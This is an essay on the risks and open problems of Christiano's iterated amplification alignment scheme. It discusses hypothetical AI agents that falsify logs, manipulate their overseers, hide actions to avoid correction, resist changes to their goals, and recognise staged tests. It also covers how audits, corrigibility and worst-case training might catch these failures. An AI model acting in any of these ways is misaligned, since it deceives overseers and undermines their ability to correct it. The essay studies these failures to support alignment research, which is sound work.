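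Christiano allowed a very smart human, or a large group of humans, to stand in for the single person. Something like this is needed because an AI may do things no individual could, such as conduct ten thousand negotiations at once. But it makes the test harder to apply, because nobody can observe what a trustworthy, far more intelligent person would find difficult. People who disagree about a case can each imagine a different person and reach a different verdict.

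The test also says nothing about how bad an excluded problem might be. A successor built in good faith could still be disastrous.

### Searches that training puts inside the network

Both the reply and the test work best when an agent is clearly separate from the tools it uses. Training can blur that separation. It adjusts a network to raise its score, and on many tasks a network scores better if it contains a procedure for comparing options and choosing the best. Researchers call this mesa-optimisation, because training is itself an optimisation process and it produces a network that also optimises. The network's objective may differ from the one used in training.

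In the fleet example, training might reward punctual deliveries as recorded in each port's log. As long as the logs are accurate, a network that searches for punctual deliveries and one that searches for good log entries will earn the same reward, so training could produce either. The two behave differently only when the agent gets a chance to edit a log.

The training algorithm produced this search. Nobody wrote it, and the agent never decided to adopt it, so on Christiano's reply it falls within the scheme's task. The aligned counterpart needs to match the skill the search provides, and engineers have to make sure the search is not aimed at the wrong thing. The human test leads to the same conclusion, because a trustworthy manager has no hidden urge to falsify logs. Christiano also treated the danger as a problem he had to solve. In *Prize for probable problems* he used an older name, "optimization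 daemons", and provisionally granted that they would be catastrophic if nobody could train robust models. One of the potentially fatal obstacles he listed for his approach was that no method might be able to guarantee good behaviour in the worst case.

This makes the promise about a fixed design more ambitious than it sounds. A network might start to plan internally once it is large enough, even if smaller versions only followed habits. Enlarging the network doesn't change any algorithm, so the scheme is supposed to keep working.

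A network that learns while it runs is harder to classify. Language models can pick up a new rule from a few examples in their input, without any change to their parameters. The fleet agent might develop a new scheduling method this way during a year-long job. Its general ability to learn would come from training, but it would learn the method itself from experience. It would be unclear whether the training algorithm did this optimisation or the agent "decided" to do it, because the distinction assumes an agent that is separate from its methods and chooses among them. The human test doesn't help much, since trustworthy people also acquire habits of thought that they never chose.

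It may be more useful to ask whether the agent still controls the new method. If the agent can examine the method, notice that it produces bad schedules and drop it, the method is much like the program written at the terminal. If the method can change what the agent is trying to do, the scheme has to deal with it as it would with a search installed by training. Engineers would have to understand what is happening inside the trained network to distinguish these cases, because they can't tell from the AI design.

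### The charge of cheating

A clear boundary can still make a comparison unfair. A commenter on the prize post raised this possibility with a translation example that Christiano credits to the researcher Wei Dai.

A bilingual person has learned to translate by seeing many English phrases with their French translations. The person can use this knowledge only by reading a sentence and translating it, and can't write it out as rules for assistants. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano proposes breaking the task into pieces anyway, so that no translator sees the whole sentence. Short, simple questions leave less room for an attack, but the translations get worse. He writes that after enough rounds, the agent may know no French and be able only to recommend a dictionary.

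A rival could run iterated amplification with larger pieces, letting its translators read whole sentences, and produce better translations by accepting a greater risk of attack. The commenter thought that a scheme meant to be competitive should at least compete with "minor variations" of itself. Otherwise, Christiano was "cheating" by letting aligned AI use a technique that its competitors weren't allowed to use. The commenter argued that the scheme could be aligned if it used small enough pieces, or perform as well as the best AI if it used larger ones, but not both. Yet readers had the impression that it could do both, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra had said so in a summary of the scheme.

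Christiano replied that translation is a case of a more general problem, in which people have a useful source of data, here the human translator, that may be malign. An AI can pick up something harmful by learning from such a source or just by consulting it, and the right precautions depend on the source. Translation requires someone to reason about human psychology, whereas with a message from aliens, people would have to coordinate not to use it or else let the aliens take over.

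He argued that these problems exist with or without AI, so it was not deceptive to set them aside. But he conceded that his own definition would count learning from a malign source as an alignment problem, since the result is a malign AI, and agreed that he should state his claim more carefully. He took Cotra's summary to assume that the AI has no malign data source, and accepted that this was slightly misleading if humans are such a source. Still, he didn't think the problem was particularly important, and said that most people he had discussed it with were sceptical of it.

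This is a reasonable account of what the scheme promises, but it is less convincing as an answer about competition, because a customer choosing between two translation services has no reason to care which one treated human expertise as dangerous. As a partial remedy, Christiano's essay suggests that the AI could learn a good policy for consulting people and other outside sources, weigh the benefit against the risk, and store what it learns. He says this does not eliminate the problem but may isolate it from the problem of training the agent.

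The exclusion also covers much more than translation. Christiano wrote in the thread that copying human expertise by imitation raises different problems from reinforcement learning, and that he did not think all of them had clean answers. Modern language models first learn to predict text, most of it written by people, and then usually go through reinforcement learning. An aligned counterpart of reinforcement learning would therefore cover only part of their training.

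### Hard cases

Christiano's writings suggest three questions to ask about a change in how engineers build AI:

- **Design:** does it alter the algorithm that trains the agent or the algorithm that runs it?
- **New ideas:** does the scheme need a new insight before engineers can apply it again?
- **Human test:** would a trustworthy person in the AI's place face the same problem?

The verdicts below apply these questions to cases that Christiano mostly did not discuss. They are interpretations, and a reader could reasonably decide several of them differently. Many of these changes have become common since 2018, but the verdicts cover only how to classify them, not how much trouble they caused.

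| Change | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute | Same technique | Engineers run the same algorithms on a larger scale. |
| A new optimiser (the rule that adjusts a network's parameters in training) | Same technique | Engineers can put it into the training step and run the scheme as before. |
| A new network architecture | Usually the same technique | The scheme can train the new network in the same way, unless the overseer's checks relied on the old structure. |
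| Long reasoning before answering | Same technique | A model-free agent can treat each written step as an action, and the team can read and score the steps. |
| Memory that persists across tasks | Disputed | The agent keeps changing after training, but a trustworthy person also keeps notes. |
| Reasoning in hidden states instead of text | New technique if the overseer relied on the text | The overseer needs another way to find out how the agent reached its answer. |
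| Many agents working together | Disputed | Groups of trustworthy people also go wrong, but amplification itself depends on a group. |
| An agent that designs and trains its successor | Outside the scheme's task | A trustworthy engineer would face the same problem. |

Under a literal reading of the design question, a new optimiser counts as a new technique because it is part of the learning algorithm. But Christiano gave better optimisation methods as an example of progress that a scalable method should handle, so the question about new ideas is a better guide to what he meant. Engineers may still learn the answer to that question too late. If a new optimiser more often produced networks that search for the wrong things, engineers might not notice until the scheme had failed.

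Long reasoning brings two dangers. The first is that the agent makes an honest mistake. The scheme doesn't have to prevent every such mistake in a chain of a thousand steps, because a trustworthy person can also think for a long time and reach a wrong conclusion. The second is that, if training rewards only the final answers, an agent may learn to write steps that look sensible but have little to do with how it reached the answer. The scheme must prevent this, because a trustworthy person would not do it. Reward already creates this second danger when the agent's explanations are short.

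With persistent memory, the criteria conflict. If the memory is a file of notes, the human test excludes an honest mistake caused by an outdated note. It does not excuse every failure caused by a note, though. A secure human would not turn against the company after reading a note planted by an attacker, so the scheme has to make sure that the AI wouldn't either. The design question suggests that even a file of notes is a change, because the agent now reads and writes a store of information, and after a year its behaviour may depend on notes that no overseer scored. If each task also changes the network's parameters, the agent has a second learning algorithm that runs after training, and it is hard to see how the design has stayed fixed.

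Whether hidden reasoning is new depends on the alignment method already in use. Every neural network computes its answers in hidden states, the numbers that pass between its layers, and iterated amplification already needed a way to get honest explanations of what those states compute. Engineers who had solved that problem could treat longer hidden reasoning as another case of it, while those who had relied on reading the agent's text would need a new idea. The human test doesn't help here because it assumes that the person is trustworthy, and the overseer is still trying to establish whether the agent is.

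Groups of agents show another weakness in the human test. Christiano explicitly allowed a large group of humans to stand in for the AI, which suggests that problems of cooperation are out of scope. Yet in *Universality and security amplification* he warns that a group may not be corrigible even when every member is. Behaviour that spreads easily through the group may become powerful and resist correction. Harmless steps can also combine badly. For example, if one member works out what the user wants and another asks which behaviour is best by that description, the second optimises for a guess about the user's values as if it were certain. Christiano thought further amplification could probably deal with the spread of bad behaviour, but that people would need a better theory of incorrigible optimisation to avoid the bad combinations.

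Because its overseer is a group, the scheme has to solve these problems for the amplified team during training, even if the human test excludes similar failures among finished agents that later choose to work together. Engineers who reward a group of agents for their joint results have also changed the training process, and may need a new way to decide which agent deserves the reward.

Christiano said that an aligned AI might still have to build a new AI. On his account, the agent's own design can stay fixed while it invents a different one for its successor, and aligning the successor is then a separate problem.

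## Does alignment survive each round of training?

Even with the AI design fixed, every round of iterated amplification produces a new agent, and the scheme is safe only if each new agent is aligned. Written out in full, the induction behind the scheme runs:

1. The starting agent, A[0], is aligned.
2. If A[n] is aligned, then the team of H and many copies of A[n] is aligned.
3. If that team is aligned, then distillation with the team as overseer produces an aligned agent, A[n+1].
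4. Therefore every later agent is aligned.

The conclusion follows if the other three statements are true, but Christiano has not claimed to have established them. In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), he wrote that there is no automatic reason for alignment to survive amplification, and that the inductive argument "isn't trivial". The statements also treat alignment as something an agent either has or lacks. In practice, an agent might lose a little alignment in every round of training, or lose all of it in one round out of a hundred.

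### Starting from a weak agent

An A[0] that answers at random is harmless because it can't do much, but it hardly counts as aligned, since it isn't trying to do anything. The induction effectively begins with the first agent that has learned enough to help H.

Christiano is optimistic mainly because he thinks nobody has to align a very powerful AI from scratch. In a 2017 exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, he said that before people try to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199. Modern training adjusts a network in small steps, so its ability rises almost continuously. The most capable AI that people trust would therefore always be close in ability to the one they are training. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that unaided people could not safely deal with an arbitrarily powerful system.

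Another participant guessed Yudkowsky would answer that an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would be very useful, but that people are unlikely to get one. On this view, producing even a dull agent that is reliably aligned may take a learning algorithm so powerful that it might already create networks that search for the wrong things. Yudkowsky has made a similar argument about imitation. A person imitating a pocket calculator needs all the calculator's abilities as well as their own. By the same logic, an AI that can pass for a person of modest intelligence through a whole day of thinking is probably cleverer than that person, which would make the first useful agent already dangerous.

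Christiano replied that the first step needs only a subhuman AI, like those that existed at the time. He said anyone who thinks this step is impossible should be able to say immediately either that people can't align such systems or that such systems can't help with amplification. The other participant guessed that Yudkowsky would make the second claim, because networks would be too weak to help much until engineers added features such as attention, memory and planning, which would also bring the dangerous internal searches. Engineers have since added several of these features, and the resulting models can clearly help people with difficult work. It still matters whether a network capable enough to help is also capable enough to hide an objective of its own.

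A small gap in ability between overseer and agent is not enough to establish whether alignment survives a round of training, because the overseer can understand the agent's answers very well and still not know why the agent gives them.

### When aligned agents work as a team

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives an example of a team that goes wrong without any bad members. The operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents suggests doing this by increasing the number of views, and another group takes on that job without understanding its purpose. The second group succeeds by counting every view three times. Nobody meant to deceive the operator, but the team has spent its effort inflating the view count.

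Yudkowsky thought the problem was much more general. Christiano had told him that, before distillation, a very large team might consist of people who each live for one day and pass messages along, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky compared this to the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Because the man doesn't understand the conversation, he can't use it to order the food he likes. Likewise, an agent can apply its good intentions only to things it understands. If the team designs a machine that no member understands, no member can tell whether the machine will do harm.

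Christiano agreed that a system built from aligned parts can be misaligned, but he argued that misalignment is caused by something in the system that optimises for the wrong result. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing such optimisation, and repeat. On this view, a team doesn't fail just because its members lack an overview, so critics have to show that ordinary teamwork creates pressure towards bad results.

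In March 2018, the researcher Stuart Armstrong gave an example of how alignment could be lost. H puts a question to many copies of A[n], each with a different random seed, and stops when one returns a plan that H likes. Distillation then trains A[n+1] to produce plans H likes quickly. After a few more rounds, the agents may be extremely good at persuading H, although nobody wanted that. Closer checking may not help, because if H rejects answers that look manipulative, the process favours manipulation that H doesn't notice. Armstrong thought this fault was easy to patch, but he objected to relying on patches, since people who can find no more faults may just have run out of ideas.

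An entrant to *Prize for probable problems* pointed to another natural habit. To choose an action, H may consider many options, asking one copy what each would lead to and another how good that result would be. This is a search, and it will find any result that H overrates. H could avoid this by following careful rules for using the team, but the entrant doubted that anyone could write them down.

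Armstrong also thought "preserving alignment" was the wrong description of what the scheme needs. A spam filter is aligned with its users while it can only sort mail, but that is little evidence of what it would do if it controlled who can send messages. In each round, the new agent takes on larger tasks than the old one and has more options. Even if A[n+1] performs all of A[n]'s tasks faithfully, the round also has to extend alignment to tasks that A[n] never attempted.

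### Why Christiano relies on corrigibility

Christiano saw two ways to strengthen the induction. He could change how the team works or require each round to preserve a property stronger than alignment. He chose corrigibility as the stronger property.

The FAQ explains the choice with an example. A manager asks an assistant to check that a project is on track, that assistant asks another, and so on. Even if every assistant means well, the hundredth may have a badly distorted idea of what the manager wants. A corrigible assistant also suspects that her idea may be distorted, so she asks before acting on it. The FAQ describes corrigibility as roughly alignment plus extreme caution about whether one is aligned and cautious enough.

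Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* defines corrigibility narrowly, as an AI's tendency to let humans change its values. It also mentions the complaint that an AI that doesn't resist change is easy to turn evil. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano used the word in the broadest possible sense, for an AI that also helps people find out whether they built the right AI, avoid unpleasant surprises and keep control of their resources.

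*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) gives a standard reason to expect AI to resist correction. It argues that almost all rational agents have a motive to preserve their own preferences. For example, an AI that wants to fill a warehouse with boxes has a motive to stop an engineer from changing its goal, because it expects the change to result in fewer boxes.

Christiano thought that an AI built to satisfy its overseer's short-term preferences would be an exception. When the overseer presses the off button, she wants the AI to turn off, so it does. He contrasted this AI with one that accepts correction only because it shares people's long-term values and expects correction to serve those values. If the second AI's values differ even slightly from people's, it gains a reason to work against people.

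Christiano made two further claims about corrigibility. One is that it is easy to learn. An AI needs detailed knowledge of people to plan their lives well, but only a vague idea of them to predict that they object to being lied to or killed. Such predictions should become more accurate as AI becomes more capable. He also thought that recognising whether a plan misleads someone is easier than inventing a misleading plan.

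The other claim is that corrigibility is self-correcting. An agent with a slightly wrong idea of its overseer's preferences still knows that the overseer would want that idea corrected. If it helps build a successor, it will try to give it the overseer's actual preferences, not its own distorted version. Christiano called this a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that a wide range of starting points lead towards acceptable behaviour. He compared it to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, because a small stumble does little harm.

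A toy calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each round adds 2 units of error to an agent's idea of what people want. If agents pass all of their errors on, the total after 100 rounds is 200 units. But if each round also corrects half of the error it inherits, then

e[n+1] = 0.5 × e[n] + 2

where e[n] is the error after n rounds. Starting from zero, the error never rises above 4 units, because at that level each round removes as much as it adds. The rule applies only while the agent still seeks correction, however. An agent with a large enough error may start hiding things from its overseer, and then nothing pulls it back.

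Christiano therefore expected the main danger to be a sudden failure that throws an agent out of the basin. He accepted that learned corrigibility can't protect against this on its own, because the learning itself could fail.

Yudkowsky shared the intuition that corrigibility has a simple core, but he did not want to rely on it unless people could formalise and check it. An AI might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave very differently when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how an AI reasons, rather than to be a principle the AI would reconsider. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people could state a clean version of the concept in advance and that it would play an important role in analysing AI systems.

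The FAQ's list of major open problems for the agenda includes a formal account of corrigibility and a proof that the basin exists and that trained systems would land in it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) makes progress on a narrower version of corrigibility, in which an AI accepts changes that people request through designated channels. According to the paper, earlier work had not specified any goals that were both corrigible and competitive. The paper offers a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without losing performance. Engineers would still need to know that a trained network had acquired the goal they specified.

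### Can an agent learn corrigibility, and is it enough?

Dai's objection, which won $5,000, half of Christiano's prize, is about how an agent would learn corrigibility. When Dai tried to describe what he does to be corrigible, he found that he builds a model of the user, uses it to work out what a request means, and balances the user's values against the need to keep the user in control. As with translation, people can't explain most of the knowledge involved. Christiano had proposed that the agent learn from an overseer who saw only small pieces of each task. Dai argued that such an agent would miss much of this knowledge and become an overly literal assistant.

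The agent could try to learn the rest from people outside the scheme, but Dai thought it would face the same choice. Long, rich exchanges might corrupt those people, while short ones would leave out information the agent needs.

Dai gave the example of an AI that is asked to make money and hacks into his bank because it doesn't know he would consider that wrong. Christiano did not count this as a failure of corrigibility. In his view, the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew that Dai would otherwise correct it. He thought training could plausibly prevent such behaviour, because it requires the AI to do something specific to avoid correction, but training can't remove every gap in an AI's knowledge. He expected a competent agent to avoid hacking the bank anyway, and did not think such a mistake would be severe enough to push an agent out of the basin.

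Dai acknowledged that he had seriously misunderstood Christiano, though he said the 2017 essay had given others the same impression. Christiano called the objection reasonable but not decisive. He hoped to find a core of reasoning that never optimises against its user and that gets better at understanding the user as amplification proceeds. He was not optimistic about finding one that understood the user well from the start. The objection therefore still matters in the early rounds, when agents may understand people too poorly to enter the basin.

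The exchange also showed how easily a team could introduce incorrigible behaviour. Christiano wrote that its members should never ask "What is the fastest way to make the user some toast?" because the answer could be a method that takes away the user's control. They should ask for the fastest corrigible way, or for the pros and cons along with the method. He thought it looked feasible to take this care at every step of a large calculation, but he wasn't sure.

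Armstrong (2018) argued in *The limits of corrigibility* that nobody can make a powerful AI corrigible without first working out what people value. In his example, an elderly billionaire wants to look through family photographs before dividing his money among his grandnephews. His valet would manipulate him by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top, whereas a representative selection seems fair. But if the billionaire wants to learn what makes a good charity, even honest teaching will shape what he comes to value. The valet could emphasise administrative costs, animals or health, and each would fit the billionaire's vague ideas.

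Forbidding a list of tricks would not solve this if an AI could convince anyone of anything in an hour's pleasant conversation. Armstrong concluded that people would have to judge a powerful AI by comparing where it leads them with where they ought to end up. An AI that knew where they ought to end up would have nearly finished discovering human values and could simply pursue them. He still thought weaker forms of corrigibility could be useful while people worked on that problem.

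Christiano preferred to test what the AI is trying to do. He could ask it about the purpose of a conversation. If it said it wanted him to believe X, he would tell it not to influence him in ways he didn't endorse, and a corrigible AI would stop. If it lied, he could ask related questions and look for inconsistencies. The AI could pass only by telling an elaborate set of consistent lies, which is very different from an honest misunderstanding. Armstrong replied that a manipulative AI might not need to lie. The valet could truthfully say he wanted to help his employer write the best possible will.

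Dai then imagined an honest AI with a slightly biased understanding of moral philosophy, which explains its arguments clearly and persuades the user to adopt a mistaken value. A corrigible AI would defer to that new value, so the basin would move with the user. Christiano agreed that the AI should defer to users as they currently are, and that their values could drift. He considered this a separate and less urgent problem, and noted that other technologies and social changes also alter people's values. On his definition, every round of training could preserve corrigibility perfectly while users gradually came to want something they would once have rejected.

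### What distillation may lose or add

A corrigible team still has to pass its corrigibility on to a new network. Yudkowsky thought an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, and this interested him more than anything else in Christiano's approach. The trustworthiness of an approximate copy depends on what it gets wrong. A system that behaved exactly like Christiano, only a little less intelligently, would be fairly safe, but one that people merely can't distinguish from him might differ in any way they can't detect.

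Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Engineers can easily check that the program works, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to transmit mobile phone signals. Training that rewards solved cubes does not rule out such hidden behavior. A fleet agent that searches for good log entries instead of punctual deliveries could pass its training in the same way.

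Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He wanted to arrange training so that an imperfect copy would be less capable but no less aligned. Besides amplification, this required informed oversight and reliable behaviour in the worst case. He told Yudkowsky that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

#### Informed oversight

Informed oversight requires the overseer to know everything the trainee knows that bears on the trainee's answer. General intelligence is not enough for this, just as an auditor who is a far better accountant than the clerk she checks may still not know which receipts he forged.

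In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano described an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, but then they give up control. The alternative is to reject everything they don't understand, but that permanently rules out many things the AI could do and would give a less cautious competitor an advantage.

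Amplification could help because a team much stronger than the trainee might be able to work through the argument. Christiano suggested training a system that generates explanations and shares part of its network with the trainee, so that it can draw on the same internal knowledge. The team would use these explanations in the random audits the FAQ describes.

The penalty needed to deter deception depends on how well the audits work. Suppose a deceptive answer earns the agent 1 extra point if the team doesn't catch it, and the team audits 1 answer in 100. If an audit always exposes deception, any penalty above 99 points makes deception unprofitable on average. If audits expose only half of the deceptive answers they check, the penalty has to exceed 199 points. If the agent knows something that no audit can uncover, no penalty is large enough. Christiano listed this as a possible fatal obstacle,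 because informed oversight might be impossible even if amplification works quite well.

The entrant who worried about H's search habits also asked why the scheme needs amplification. If engineers can prove that distillation passes corrigibility from the team to a new agent, perhaps they could use the same method to pass it directly from H to a powerful agent. Christiano agreed that they could skip amplification if they could do this without a more powerful overseer. The distillation premise is easier to satisfy than direct transfer from H because it assumes a strong and trustworthy overseer, which amplification must produce for the amplification premise to hold.

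#### Situations that nobody can test

Another commenter on the prize objected that alignment depends heavily on what an AI does in extreme situations, which people can't easily test. Powerful AI is itself an extreme situation. Even the first round of training might produce an agent that behaves well only until it gets a real chance to take control.

Christiano assumed that an agent would handle unusual situations less skilfully, because it has learned shortcuts that suit its training. His main concern was that it should remain corrigible in them. This requires corrigibility to be a coherent idea that is fairly easy to learn, which he thought likely but far from certain. It also requires methods that prevent catastrophic failures in situations outside the agent's training. He suspected that such methods could work, but was even less confident about them.

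Random testing can't provide this assurance. If an agent answers a million test questions without a disaster, engineers can be 95% confident that it causes a disaster on fewer than about 3 in a million similar questions. If it answers a billion such questions a day, that still allows for about 3,000 disasters a day. The test also provides no evidence about kinds of questions it didn't include.

Worst-case training is an attempt to do better by looking for failures deliberately. Christiano considered three approaches promising:

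- **Adversarial training:** engineers train the agent on the tempting situations that a red team constructs.
- **Verification:** engineers try to prove that the agent will never behave badly in a defined range of situations.
- **Transparency:** engineers learn enough about the agent's internal workings to see why it won't behave badly.

Each approach covers a weakness in another. A red team can stage a fake opportunity to seize power, but a capable agent may recognise the test. A proof would cover situations the red team missed, but only if engineers can define "behaving badly" precisely. Transparency might reveal a hidden goal before it has any effect. In 2018, however, the FAQ described robustness to hostile inputs and human understanding of neural networks as broad open questions in machine learning. It also said Christiano considered his agenda far from complete.

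People could also limit an AI's options, which would keep it out of some extreme situations where its alignment would have to hold. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes a path to safe AI that involves controlling both an AI's options and its motivations. Limiting options helps most while people can still enforce the limits, so it supports the early rounds of training better than the later ones.

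### How errors build up over many rounds

The number of rounds wouldn't matter if every premise held perfectly, but even a small chance of failure in each round compounds. Suppose each round has an independent 1% chance of producing an incorrigible agent, and one such agent ruins all later rounds. The chance of getting through 100 rounds without producing one is then 0.99^100, or about 37%.

The result is very different if the risk falls quickly enough. The table shows, for three assumptions about the risk in round n, the chance that no round has failed.

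| Chance of failure in round n | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | almost 0% |
| 1%/n | 97% | 95% | 87% |
| 1%/n² | 98% | 98% | 98% |

If round n has a 1%/n² risk of failure, the chance of survival never falls below about 98%, because the risks from all rounds add up to less than 1.7%. If the risk is 1%/n, the total grows without limit, so failure is eventually certain, though it may take an enormous number of rounds. A scheme that has to work indefinitely therefore needs its risk to fall faster than 1/n. This is demanding because, under the 1%/n² rule, round 100 can have only a one-in-a-million chance of failure, even though its agent is far more capable than the first.

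Amplification by itself raises the risk of failure. If a team combines the work of ten copies, each with a 1% chance of a failure that spoils the result, the team fails almost 10% of the time. If the new agent inherits that rate, the next team will fail far more often. Even if the risk started at one in a million, multiplying it by about ten each round would make failure nearly certain within six or seven rounds.

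Christiano's remedy is reliability amplification, which combines several agents so that the group fails less often than any one member. The simplest version is a majority vote. If each voter is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, three voters give the right answer 90% of the time and five give it 94% of the time.

Voting can more than offset the damage from teamwork if the agents are reliable enough at the start. Suppose three agents vote on each of the ten pieces of work, and each agent fails 1% of the time. At least two of the three fail about 0.03% of the time, so the whole team fails about 0.3% of the time, which is less often than a single agent. Repeating the process reduces the risk further. But if each agent starts with a 5% failure rate, the same team fails about 7% of the time, and the risk grows with every round. In this example, the process reduces risk only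 if each agent's initial failure rate is below about 3.5%.

These figures all assume that errors are independent, but copies of one model share parameters and learned the same mistakes in training, so a question that misleads one will often mislead the others. Suppose that 15% of questions fool every copy, and that the copies make independent errors on the rest. If each copy is right 80% of the time overall, a majority of three is right only 84% of the time, and adding more voters can't raise accuracy above 85%. Voting makes accuracy worse on questions that most copies get wrong. If each copy has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

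Different random seeds, instructions and information can make copies disagree more, but they don't remove a goal that training gave to every copy. If every copy has the goal of deceiving H, they may all vote for the same deception. Reliability amplification is therefore most useful against occasional, unrelated failures. Shared failures require oversight and worst-case training.

Even with independent errors, voting is harder for agents than for simple calculators, because many questions have more than one good answer. If 99 answers are good and 1 is bad, three sound agents may each give a different good answer, and each answer would get one vote, just as a bad one could. Christiano proposed that three agents discuss the problem, each suggest an action, and then vote for every suggestion they find acceptable. For a longer task, they would also need to share a plan, so that the others could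 continue it if the agent who thought of it failed. He noted that the method requires agents of roughly equal ability, because a malicious and much cleverer agent could mislead the rest.

The discussion also takes time that the agents could have spent on the task, so each gain in reliability reduces capability somewhat. Christiano expected to alternate between capability amplification and reliability amplification. Suppose, for illustration, that capability amplification adds 3 units of ability but makes failure 10 times as likely, while reliability amplification removes 2 units and makes failure 100 times less likely. After one step of each, the agent is 1 unit more capable and 10 times less likely to fail. If reliability amplification removed 2 units but only halved the chance of failure, no mixture of these steps would improve both. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain,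 that alternating real procedures would improve both.

Without a theory that gives these numbers, people would have to decide after each round whether to risk another. Dai worried that this could make the world less safe. Iterated amplification looks safer than plain reinforcement learning, and its remaining dangers are hard to explain to policymakers trying to win a war or keep up with an economic rival. Those policymakers might deploy it when they would have hesitated to deploy a more obviously dangerous AI.

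## Is there a limit to what the scheme can learn to do?

Iterated amplification could fail even if every round preserved alignment perfectly, because it might stop producing better agents. If the team of H and many copies of A[n] ever becomes no more capable than A[n] alone, the next agent has nothing to learn from the team. A company that trains the same kind of network on an ordinary reward, such as profit, might keep improving its agents for years after that. Christiano's hope would then have failed even though the company and the scheme used the same AI design.

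### Capability amplification and universality

In *Capability amplification* (2016), Christiano asked how to use one policy, A, to build a better one. A policy is a rule that gives an output for every input, so an agent's policy covers all its answers and actions. The better policy can be extremely slow. For example, if A answers in one second, the human, H, may spend a whole day on each answer and consult many copies of A.

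In his example, A has all the facts needed to say whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, but can't put them together. H asks A how people measure solubility, and A replies that they see how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed amount of water. H then asks how much of each dissolves in a litre of water, and A answers 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. H concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

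One gain of this kind doesn't show that more will follow. Christiano calls a policy reachable if a chain of amplifications leads to it from a policy that does nothing. Ideally, every policy would be reachable. An obstruction, the precise form of a capability ceiling, is a line dividing policies so that amplification never makes a policy below it as good as any policy above it.

He gave an example of a limit that no number of copies can overcome. In it, H's brain contains a random rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. The only way to find the value of a string is to read it to H, one bit per second, and ask. In one day, H can hear at most 86,400 bits. The value of a string with 86,401 bits has no connection with the values of shorter strings, so a million copies of H can't work it out either. Human knowledge isn't random in this way, but some of it may be equally hard to use in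 pieces. Christiano thought the importance of such an obstruction depends on what the knowledge is about.

A system is universal if its abilities have no ceiling once it passes some starting level. If people are universal, a large enough group of them can do arbitrarily sophisticated thinking, even if each person does only a little. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano accepts that a universal group would still fail at some problems because it lacks particular knowledge or expertise, but he hopes it could learn to get what it needs from the outside world.

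His later post *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) says the scalability of iterated amplification seems to depend on this property. It asks whether some kinds of reasoning work even though people fundamentally can't understand them. It also defines a stricter property, "ascription universality", which a question-answering system has if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. The stricter property matters for oversight because a team that knows less than the agent it is training can't tell when the agent is misleading it.

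Yudkowsky illustrated a possible ceiling with a neural network that plays better Go the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Engineers could train a second network to produce the first one's conclusions immediately, then let the second one run for longer. It would reach the same standard of play sooner and then stop improving, because it gets no outside information about which moves win. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't think this was a strong objection, because he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers, even if each had only a short time to think.

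### Can short-lived helpers replace years of study?

Christiano himself proposed a test in which H, who has never encountered calculus, has one day to produce a very good textbook on general relativity, helped by other copies of H who also last one day. There may be no way to teach H the theory in that time. The understanding would then have to be spread across the copies, and individual sentences would still have to explain the theory correctly even though no copy understands it. He said this "sounds like a hard problem."

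Distillation doesn't solve this problem if each agent only imitates its team. An agent from an earlier round could explain calculus to H only if it had learned calculus from its own team. Christiano pointed out that one can replace each agent in the calculation with the team that trained it, then do the same for the agents in that team, until only copies of H remain. If no arrangement of one-day copies of H can write the textbook, more rounds of imitation won't help.

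An agent that learns from reward could discover something its team would never have thought of, provided the team recognises that it is good. This would raise the limit on what the scheme can learn if judging work is much easier than producing it. Christiano suspected that the difference between the two is mostly superficial. People with a reliable way to evaluate expert arguments would find it much easier to build such arguments together, so he expected judging and producing to involve most of the same difficulties.

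Yudkowsky pressed the same objection with Hessian-free optimisation, a technique engineers once used to train neural networks. He chose it because he knew of no everyday analogy that explains it well enough for someone to use it in a design. The workers he imagined each work for a single day. They know arithmetic at the start and can learn algebra by the end. He thought they could invent the technique only by carrying out the steps of some other intelligent program that they didn't understand. He wasn't sure that workers of below-average intelligence, with one day each, would ever invent the wheel.

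Christiano answered that they disagreed about whether people can split up intellectual work. He said they should look for simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and run the experiment.

A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* similarly objected that the amplified team looked like an organisation that gets menial tasks done very fast, whereas the commenter expected the decisive advantage to come from making discoveries and generating ideas. The commenter added that new insights would reach the assistants slowly if engineers had to retrain them each time, and that a shared knowledge base seemed better.

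Christiano's most general version of amplification gives the agents a large external memory. They can run programs on it and send one another pointers to anything stored there, so work can continue for much longer than any one worker's day. But notes help only a reader who can understand them in the time available. Scientists also build on the notes of people who have died, but they spend years learning to read them. The disagreement is therefore over whether every difficult idea can be put in a form that someone can use correctly after a day or less.

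### Skills that people can't explain

Translation is hard to split up in much the same way as the random rule, and Christiano accepts that the team will get worse at it. Universality depends on whether the team can recover the lost performance in some other way.

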